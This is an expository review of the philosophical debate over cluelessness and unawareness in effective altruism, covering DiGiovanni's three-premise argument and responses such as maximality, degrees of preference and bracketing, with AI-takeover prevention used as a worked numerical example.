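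DiGiovanni applies the model to AI control by sorting possible futures according to whose values become permanent. The table shows two of his cases, which differ only in how good the future would be under relatively benevolent humans.

| Whose values become permanent | Change in probability | Value, first case | Value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
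| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other outcome | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In another pair of cases, he keeps the values fixed, and the work lowers the probability of a rogue AI future by 0.2 percentage points in both. If all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, the net effect is +0.0010. If four-fifths of it goes to "any other outcome", which he values here at −0.2, the net effect is −0.0003.

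DiGiovanni made these numbers up, as he acknowledges, but argues that he has no grounds for narrower ranges. The calculation shows that ranges this wide leave the sign undetermined, but not that they should be this wide. For simplicity, he also lets the values vary independently. A reader might think that whatever makes a future under benevolent humans good would also improve one under AI. That would rule out some combinations, perhaps including the second case in the table, but the reversal with fixed values would remain.

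### The normative premise

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises:

- Normative: to prefer A to B on impartial grounds, you need grounds for expecting that an idealised version of you, who could weigh all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
- Conceptual: if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. The two are then incomparable.
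- Empirical: because of unawareness, our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

Critics call the first premise too demanding. One pointed out that an idealised self might be able to calculate how a coin will land, whereas we have to make do with a credence of 0.5. In clarifications published in September 2026, DiGiovanni replied that you need only expect, not know, that your idealised self would favour an action. Consider a bet that wins you 3 if the coin lands heads and loses you 1 if it lands tails. Your idealised self would value it at either 3 or −1. You can't tell which, but the average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, so you are justified in taking the bet. He also allows the expectation to rest on rough, informal weighing. He denies that the balance of reasons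 favours giving to an effective charity, for example, but not that there are impartial reasons to give.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) considers a case where a better-informed researcher, whose evidence you can't inspect, reports that A has better consequences. The paper argues that her report is evidence about the consequences, much as a doctor's advice is evidence about treatments. This seems right, but DiGiovanni's wording of the premise already allows such indirect evidence. The paper accepts that deferring to better-informed evaluators gives no guidance when they disagree, and that whether anyone is well enough informed is an empirical question.

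Other critics reject the conclusion outright. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism, which would leave us with almost no beliefs if we had to prove each one to a sceptic's satisfaction. And some actions seem obviously better for the world than others. DiGiovanni replies that we don't perceive directly that an action is impartially better. It is better because of its consequences, so a belief that it is better can be no more secure than our beliefs about those consequences. This is a good reply to someone who relies on intuition alone, but it is less effective against someone who is more confident that preventing a nuclear war is good than that all three premises are true, since each premise also rests partly on intuition.

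### The conceptual premise

The simplest way to reject the second premise is to insist on precise expected values. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that unawareness threatens them no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases we lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can specify the outcomes we are trading off. An impartial altruist's values apply to detailed outcomes, but under unawareness she can describe outcomes only in outline. She could still assign each outline a number, but he thinks she would have no reason to choose that number over many others.

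The researchers Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman defend precision on the grounds that it leads to better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because to say that one method does better on average, we need precise weights for the different types of decision, and he doubts we can justify them. His objection seems too strict for short-term forecasts, because people can score them and may agree well enough on the weights, but nobody has any scores to average for effects on the far future.

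Some also argue that incomparability leaves an agent open to a sure loss. Suppose she has A, and its advantage over B ranges from −3 to +5. Neither is better, so she may swap A for B. Someone then offers her A again with its value reduced by 1. The advantage of this worse version over B ranges from −4 to +4, so she may swap again, and she ends up with something definitely worse than what she started with. DiGiovanni replies that she can refuse the second swap, because nothing in her preferences requires it. Her choice would then depend on what she gave up earlier. Defenders of the argument think a rational choice should depend only on the options still ahead, but DiGiovanni finds this principle much less plausible than his own normative premise.

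Lewis also suggests that our best guesses only need to be slightly better than chance. Forecasters often do well on hard geopolitical questions without a full model of the causes, so our hunches about which actions are better may carry some information too. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence but says it has to be weighed against reasons to think our hunches reflect other things, such as which ideas we find interesting. He thinks it is unclear how to weigh these considerations, and that using another hunch to set the weights would raise the same problem.

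These replies to Lewis and to the defenders of precision depend on a contested judgement about what counts as arbitrary. When a participant in *AMA* (2026), a question session with DiGiovanni, asked which distributions belong in the representor, DiGiovanni said he had no complete standard and doubted that anyone does. He suggested trying to set credences as a precise Bayesian would, and including all the candidate distributions whenever the choice among them seems arbitrary. But precise Bayesians don't agree about when the choice seems arbitrary. Michael Dickens, who contributed to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), says he can't imagine weighing the cases for and against an action and finding neither that they are equally strong nor that one is stronger. DiGiovanni thinks people are often in this position. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this disagreement.

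### The empirical premise

We can usually ignore unawareness in everyday life. You don't need to list every way a sandwich could harm you before you eat it. DiGiovanni says this is because we understand the mechanisms involved and similar decisions have consistently gone well. He argues that neither is true when we consider our effects on the whole cosmos. Nobody has observed a civilisation after the arrival of superintelligent AI, and people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what does good. For example, campaigns against eating beef looked good for animals until campaigners noticed that people may switch to chicken or fish, which makes many more animals suffer for the same amount of food. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science.

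Some effective altruists doubt that this record is so bad. A participant in *AMA* recalled people discussing the problem with beef campaigns many years ago, and said that early advocates of AI safety knew their warnings might backfire. On this view, the advocates misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni answered that many of them had only coarse awareness of it, and gave it too little weight because they had not thought through how the harm would happen. This may be true, but if every underestimated risk counts as coarse awareness, the record will look bad no matter what people had thought of beforehand.

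### Whether unknown effects cancel out

MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares have each suggested that effects we can't foresee should make no difference to our choices. Any action might cause great harm through some strange chain of events, but it might equally do great good, so the two cancel out in expectation.

DiGiovanni agrees that symmetry can justify a precise credence. In *AMA* he discussed an urn in which every coin biased towards grey is matched by another equally biased towards black. If you draw a coin at random and toss it, your credence in grey should be 0.5. His September clarifications add that his argument concerns consequences about which we have ambiguous information, not those about which we have none. Ambiguous here means that the considerations on each side are weighty and it is unclear which are weightier. Ignoring the catch-all would not be enough to escape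 the argument, because the possibilities we have thought of are also too coarse to evaluate.

DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that may be conscious. Suppose you realise that the campaign could help misaligned AI take over by winning it human sympathy. Whether this should make you more pessimistic about effects you have not yet thought of depends on how you came to think of this one. If you usually notice the benefits of projects because you are biased towards action, you may have missed many more harms. If you are unduly averse to risk, you may have noticed most of the harms already. DiGiovanni sees no non-arbitrary way to weigh these biases, and so no reason to assume that they balance exactly.

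He also argues that discovering a new consideration breaks the symmetry, but this alone doesn't show that there was no symmetry before. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, your credence in heads can be exactly 0.5 even though seeing the result of one toss would change it. The argument is stronger because altruists have already made many discoveries, so their evidence is no longer symmetrical.

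One reader of the 2026 restatement replied that if we know how our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that we do have evidence, but that it points in several directions and leaves the overall correction unclear.

Dickens defends cancelling out with the example of two piles of weights he can't see. The person who built them is right-handed, which might have made the right pile heavier, but she also reads left to right, which might have made the left pile heavier. He would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, yet he expects no difference on average. He accepts that even slight further evidence would then give him a view about which pile is heavier. On DiGiovanni's account, such evidence may not settle the question if the earlier reasons were hard to weigh against each other. Both positions are coherent, and the dispute is again about whether treating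 the reasons as balanced is a sensible default or an arbitrary choice.

### Everyday choices and forecasting

Dickens also objects more broadly that the argument proves too much. Unawareness lies outside our models by definition, so he asks how anyone can know that eating a sandwich involves less of it than planning for the far future. You have never eaten this particular sandwich before, and relying on earlier ones assumes that they were similar enough. Forecasters make the same assumption when they use their record up to 2025 to support predictions about 2027. Dickens places dice, geopolitics and the far future on a single scale of predictability, and sees no justification for a cutoff.

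In his September clarifications, DiGiovanni accepts that everyday choices differ from impartial altruistic ones only in degree. Everyday choices also have imprecise expected values, but the ranges are narrow enough that one option is still better throughout. Expected values stop giving guidance once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He also doubts that forecasters' track records show enough precision for cosmic comparisons. To choose between two projects, an altruist has to compare very small chances of preventing a catastrophe with very small chances of causing one. Skilled forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate.

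This answers the charge that DiGiovanni needs a difference in kind, but it doesn't fully answer Dickens's question about how we know the degree. DiGiovanni accepts that people don't literally have representors and so have to judge informally how imprecise their expected values are. He lets them trust their judgement that imprecision about the far future is past the threshold, but not their judgement that one action is better for the far future. He can defend this by saying that the first judgement has more evidence behind it, including the list of past reversals. That defence depends on the strength of the evidence, which critics dispute.

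### Unawareness as limited computation

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) tries to measure how much unawareness is left. In his model, an altruist often has all the relevant facts but has not yet worked out what they imply. The beef campaigner may know that people will switch to smaller animals and that each of these provides less food, but not have considered the two facts together.

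Let v be your current estimate of how much better A is than B. West assumes, much as Awareness Reflection does for credences, that you can't predict the direction in which further thought will move the estimate. Let R be the total squared movement you still expect. A standard inequality in probability theory then limits the chance that unlimited reflection would reverse your ranking:

P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

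When v is 3, the chance is at most 10 per cent if R is 1 and at most 50 per cent if R is 9.

You can estimate R from how much your view has changed so far, if you tend to think of the most important considerations first. West compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which searches for longer if its top move keeps changing. In his example, the top move changes on the 16th and 18th rounds of search, and the program stops on the 20th, once that move has stayed the same for three rounds.

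The inequality is sound, but the result depends on R. If you discover considerations in a biased order, a quiet period may mean only that you have stopped noticing the important ones. One reader objected that chess programs learn from huge numbers of similar games, whereas the future may be unlike anything we know. West agreed that some scepticism about estimates of R is warranted. His model also assumes a precise v, which the conceptual premise denies, and it covers only what you could work out from facts you already have. West thinks the most compelling reversals came from facts that people lacked at the time, and he treats these as ordinary uncertainty, which may remain vast.

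### Where the threshold lies

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, accepts most of the argument and asks where understanding becomes too coarse. In his story, a train stops at a series of increasingly realistic decisions, and passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary. They assume for the sake of argument that human extinction would be bad. At the first stop they decide whether to press a button that is certain to cause it, and nearly everyone stays on board. Later stops include preventing an American nuclear strike on Russia and persuading the US government to spend more on nuclear non-proliferation.

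Each step adds ways for a good deed to backfire. Survivors of a failed attempt to destroy humanity might become better at preventing the next one, much as small forest fires can prevent larger ones. This possibility hardly matters if the attacker is a superintelligent AI that would almost certainly succeed, but it matters more if many people would survive. Extra spending on non-proliferation might also distract governments from greater dangers or make rival states more suspicious. One of Buhler's characters always stops before the first realistic decision, but can't say exactly where the border is.

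A vague border doesn't refute the argument, since a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary. The early stops do show that the empirical premise can't hold for every imaginable choice, but DiGiovanni doesn't claim that it does. He told a reader in August 2026 that we are "probably" clueless about any two actions at present, and that much more evidence and better models of the cosmos might change this. One commenter thought the button proves little because its description already includes the long-term outcome. Buhler answered with the case of the superintelligent AI, where the outcome is very likely but not guaranteed. He asks why every decision that people actually face should lie beyond the border. One realistic pair of comparable actions would refute the conclusion as DiGiovanni states it, but Buhler doesn't try to supply one.

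## How to act if total consequences cannot be compared

Effective altruists have proposed several strategies meant to do well whatever unforeseen events occur. In the fourth post of his sequence, DiGiovanni argues that if his three premises are true, none of these strategies avoids the problem of comparing total consequences.

### Strategies that seem robust

One proposal is to copy what worked in the past. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800, who might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would do good. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence for the proposal. But the results over those two centuries on Earth depended mostly on economics and human biology, and he doubts that the same mechanisms determine the welfare of all sentient beings. Even on Earth, whether these strategies worked depends on whose welfare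 counts, since the stability that helped people may also have helped factory farming spread.

Another proposal is to trust simple arguments, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. DiGiovanni agrees that any one long chain of effects is unlikely. But there are a great many such chains, and together they may outweigh the simple effects unless they happen to cancel out.

An altruist could also save money or do research and leave the big decisions to better-informed successors. In *AMA*, DiGiovanni guesses that people are getting slightly better at predicting the far future, partly because AI progress makes the mechanisms that will shape it easier to reason about. But he thinks saving and research have side effects too. Other people might copy the saver and neglect an urgent project, or the researcher might convince herself to choose a worse intervention than she would have otherwise.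 He says these sound like nitpicks because we give too much weight to the effects we intend.

He considers preventing lock-in one of the strongest proposals. Lock-in is an event that fixes the course of civilisation for good, such as human extinction or a permanent takeover by AI, and it may happen soon enough to foresee.

Consider work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, on assumptions that favour it. A future under benevolent humans is certain to be better than one under rogue AI, which is certain to be better than one under malevolent humans. The work moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans, and only 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. The net effect is

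0.10 × (benevolent − rogue) − 0.01 × (rogue − malevolent).

The net effect is negative if the second gap is more than ten times the first. If the first gap is between 1 and 10 and the second between 5 and 50, the net effect ranges from −0.4 to +0.95. So the work can be incomparable with doing nothing even though the order of the three futures is certain and the odds are good. If we could show that the second gap is at most five times the first, we would know that the net effect is positive. DiGiovanni thinks we picture these futures too coarsely to show this, but the calculation alone can't support that judgement about the evidence.

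### Maximality

DiGiovanni counts one action as better than another only if it does better on every distribution in the representor. This requirement is called maximality, and Mogensen's earlier argument also relies on it. Under maximality, an action is permissible if you prefer no available alternative to it.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, apply it to one of Mogensen's examples. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives also affects population growth, which could be good or bad for later generations. In a simplified version of their model, the expected values are:

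| | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 30 | −60 to 40 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bed nets do better on some distributions and worse on others, so maximality permits either donation.

In August 2026, an EA Forum competition for responses to DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize, and Magnus Vinding and a contributor writing as Impartial Partially shared second (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

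### Ruling out actions that are never best

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, argues that even someone who accepts maximality can rule out some actions. Suppose you are choosing between A, B and C, and two distributions give them these expected values:

| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
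| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

None of A, B and C does better than another on both distributions. But C is never the best of the three, and the coin toss beats it on both, so you are justified in preferring the coin toss to C.

A theorem from game theory generalises this. If an action is not best on any distribution in the representor, some lottery over the available actions beats it on all of them. The theorem assumes that the representor also contains every weighted average of its distributions. Without these averages, the theorem could fail. Suppose C scored 6 on both distributions. It would still not be best on either, but no lottery would beat it on both, because any lottery between A and B scores 5 or less on at least one. On the even average of the two distributions, A and B each score 5 and C scores 6, so C is best there and the theorem does not rule it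 out.

If some real action is never best, DiGiovanni's conclusion that no preference is justified is false as stated. Thornley offers a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish as an example, arguing that reflecting on your present evidence could hardly convince you that giving $5 does more good than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the three donations might still be equally good, in which case $5 might tie for best. Thornley conceded that his test fails. One would instead have to ask whether reflection could ever convince you that the donation is best or joint best among all available actions, which he admits is much harder to answer.

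He also recommends choosing an action that is the single best under at least one distribution, since no alternative can beat it under every distribution. In practice, you could pick the distribution you would give if forced to name probabilities, and maximise expected value under it.

Clifton thinks that being best on one probability distribution is very weak support for an action. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. He would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views. He also doubts that anyone can tell which real actions are best on at least one distribution, because there are so many possible courses of action.

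His third doubt is about the coin toss. Once the coin lands, you will have either A or B, and you prefer neither to C, so you know in advance that you will lose the preference that led you to toss the coin. Thornley replies that to avoid this result, you would have to give up a principle such as the one that lets you prefer whatever does better on every distribution. This is a strong reply to DiGiovanni, who accepts that principle. But it offers little help to someone deciding whether to work on AI control, because doing the work and refusing to do it might each be best on some distribution.

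### Preferences that come in degrees

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to maximality itself. Suppose some sentient beings will be tortured for life unless you intervene, and the expected effect of intervening ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, you have no preference for intervening over doing nothing, but slight new evidence that removes the extra nanosecond from the range would suddenly give you a full preference for intervening. Vinding finds it implausible that one outlying distribution could make this much difference, especially as DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of the range are vague.

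Vinding suggests that preferences should come in degrees. If A does better than B on every distribution, you fully prefer A. If neither does better on every distribution, one simple formula for how far you should favour A is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B).

Suppose A's expected value ranges from −2 to 10 and B's from −3 to 3. The midpoints are 4 and 0, and the half-widths are 6 and 3, so you favour A to degree (4 − 0)/(6 + 3) = 4/9. A negative result would favour B.

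An altruist could then back the best-supported strategies in proportion to their support. Vinding suggests researching how to compare actions, and building up money and capable people for later use. These strategies are valuable partly because they help altruists respond to considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that their unintended effects may still outweigh the intended ones, as with attempts to prevent lock-in.

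Clifton worries mainly that the ranges have no clear edges. If the upper end of A's range could as easily be 1 as 10, its midpoint could be −0.5, and the formula would favour B to degree 1/9. DiGiovanni similarly sees no reason to think that the upper end is further from zero than the lower end. Vinding accepts that the degrees may be vague, but thinks this prevents a comparison only when they are close to zero. For impartial altruists, however, they may well be. If an action brings a certain benefit of 1 and its effects on the far future range from −1,000 to 1,000, the formula favours it over doing nothing to a degree of only 0.001.

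The formula also lets irrelevant background change the verdict, as an example of Vinding's shows. Here the background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on four distributions, whichever action you choose:

| | Expected value on each distribution | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

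You favour A to degree 1/2 without the background, but B to degree 1/2 with it. Vinding suggests this may be acceptable, because the background changes what you can expect in total from each action. But then events in a distant galaxy, which neither action affects, could determine which charity you should support. Clifton prefers to use the midpoint of the differences between the two actions. This avoids the problem, but it can rank three actions in a circle. Vinding's objections to maximality don't depend on this particular formula, though no graded rule that avoids both problems has appeared yet.

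### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues (including Clifton and DiGiovanni) start from the intuition that the donor should choose bed nets because saving a child is a clear benefit, while the effects on later generations are unclear. Their theory, bracketing, bases a choice on the consequences you can compare and sets aside those you can't. It assumes only that the consequences it sets aside give you no reason to choose either option, not that they cancel out.

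Bracketing has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, sets aside those for whom the options are incomparable, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing identifies the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the combined effects are comparable. It favours an option if at least one of these groups does better under that option and none does worse. In the donation example, both versions set aside future generations and favour bed nets.

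The two versions disagree in another of their examples. Your choice does not affect X, and you have no idea how likely X is, so your representor includes every probability from 0 to 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if X is true | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if X is false | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if X is true | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if X is false | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

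Person 1 is certainly better off under A. Person 2 has better prospects under A if the probability of X is above 2/3, and person 3 if it is below 1/3, so the options are incomparable for both people. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets persons 2 and 3 aside and chooses A. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because the total for all three people is 20 under B and 11 under A, whether or not X is true. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can choose an option that is certain to produce less total welfare.

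*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up choice. Person 1 can object to B, but given what you know, neither of the others has grounds to object to A. If altruistic reasons come from individual people, you should ask what is better for each person before adding anything up. The essay uses the example of an infinite line of people, one at every whole-number level of welfare. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, there is still one person at every level, so you would miss that everyone is better off if you looked only at the levels. DiGiovanni said the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version.

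In the judges' comments, Mogensen was not convinced that the bottom-up version has to choose A. Suppose we name whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy gets nothing under A, whether or not X is true, and so has a much stronger objection to A than person 1 has to B. Mogensen argues that the verdict therefore depends on how we individuate people. One could reply that "Twiggy" is a description that fits person 2 or person 3, not a further person. But we can identify most future people only by description, since our choices affect who will be born.

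Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time, or short episodes within a life, as the beneficiaries instead. DiGiovanni finds moments of a person's life more plausible than whole persons, but doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will give much guidance. Bed nets may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, in which case these effects return to the comparison.

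He had also doubted whether bracketing makes a choice morally urgent, because he would still care about the consequences he had set aside. Impartial Partially replies that ordinary uncertainty raises the same worry. If saving a life has an even chance of greatly helping or greatly harming the future, one of these will happen, yet saving the life is no less urgent. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because in the ordinary case we have a reason to treat the two possibilities as balanced.

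Both versions of bracketing can also rank options in a circle, because you may have to set aside different beneficiaries when comparing different pairs of options. Someone with circular preferences might pay for a series of swaps and end up with what she started with. Kollin and colleagues developed a version for sequences of choices that avoids such losses. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future, so even if it works, it may not support longtermist priorities.

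### Bracketing moral views

DiGiovanni applies the same idea to moral views in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). If impartial altruism can't compare any two actions, it gives no reason not to kick a puppy. Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might worry that this makes the overall verdict indeterminate. DiGiovanni argues that a view that can't compare two actions gives no grounds for objecting to either, so you can set impartial altruism aside and rely on other views, such as that cruelty is wrong.

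Under his top-down rule, one looks for the largest groups of views that together give a verdict. *Impartial Partially* points out that his reasoning fits the bottom-up version better, because a top-down rule can count a view that has no verdict of its own.

The result also depends on how you group the views. Suppose you give some weight to helping people now, which favours an intervention, and some to several longtermist views, which disagree about it. If you group the longtermist views together, the group gives no verdict, so you set it aside and intervene. But you could instead single out one longtermist view that opposes the intervention and group the others with the case for helping people now. If that group gives no verdict, you set it aside and don't intervene. DiGiovanni thinks the boundary between impartial concern for consequences and other moral reasons is not arbitrary. That boundary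 may be enough to settle the puppy case, but it doesn't determine how to group different kinds of impartial altruism.

### Acting as before

Another response is to ignore the argument. If it is right, altruists have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another, so they seem to lose nothing by assuming it is wrong and carrying on as before.

DiGiovanni replies that we can then choose using other moral norms, such as honesty and compassion, and that these may favour a different action from the one that seemed to have the best total consequences. He also says it is unclear what ignoring the argument would involve. It could mean buying bed nets or trying to account for every speculative effect one can think of.

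But his own metanormative rule may partly support the response. An altruist with some confidence in her best guesses could treat trusting them as a separate view. Because that view gives a verdict, she would not set it aside, but she would still have to weigh it against honesty and compassion.

Toby Crisford tries to make the response more precise with an example. A box holds 100 balls, each red or blue. You have seen 99 of them, all red, and must bet on the colour of the last. You should now be over 99 per cent confident that it is red if you started by treating simple patterns as more likely, but still only 50 per cent confident if you started by treating every arrangement of colours as equally likely. Crisford thinks you could reasonably adopt the first starting point just because it lets you learn from what you see.

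Altruists could start by assuming that the difference in value between two actions is usually small, roughly on the scale of one person's welfare. Strong evidence, such as data on lives saved by bed nets, could then change their estimates a lot, but speculative arguments about enormous effects would hardly change them.

This explains what ignoring the argument would mean, but the case for the assumption is practical and still open to DiGiovanni's reply that the gambler has nothing else to go on, whereas the altruist can turn to other moral norms. Some altruists would also have to change what they do under the assumption, since it favours bed nets over AI-safety work justified mainly by its effect on the far future.
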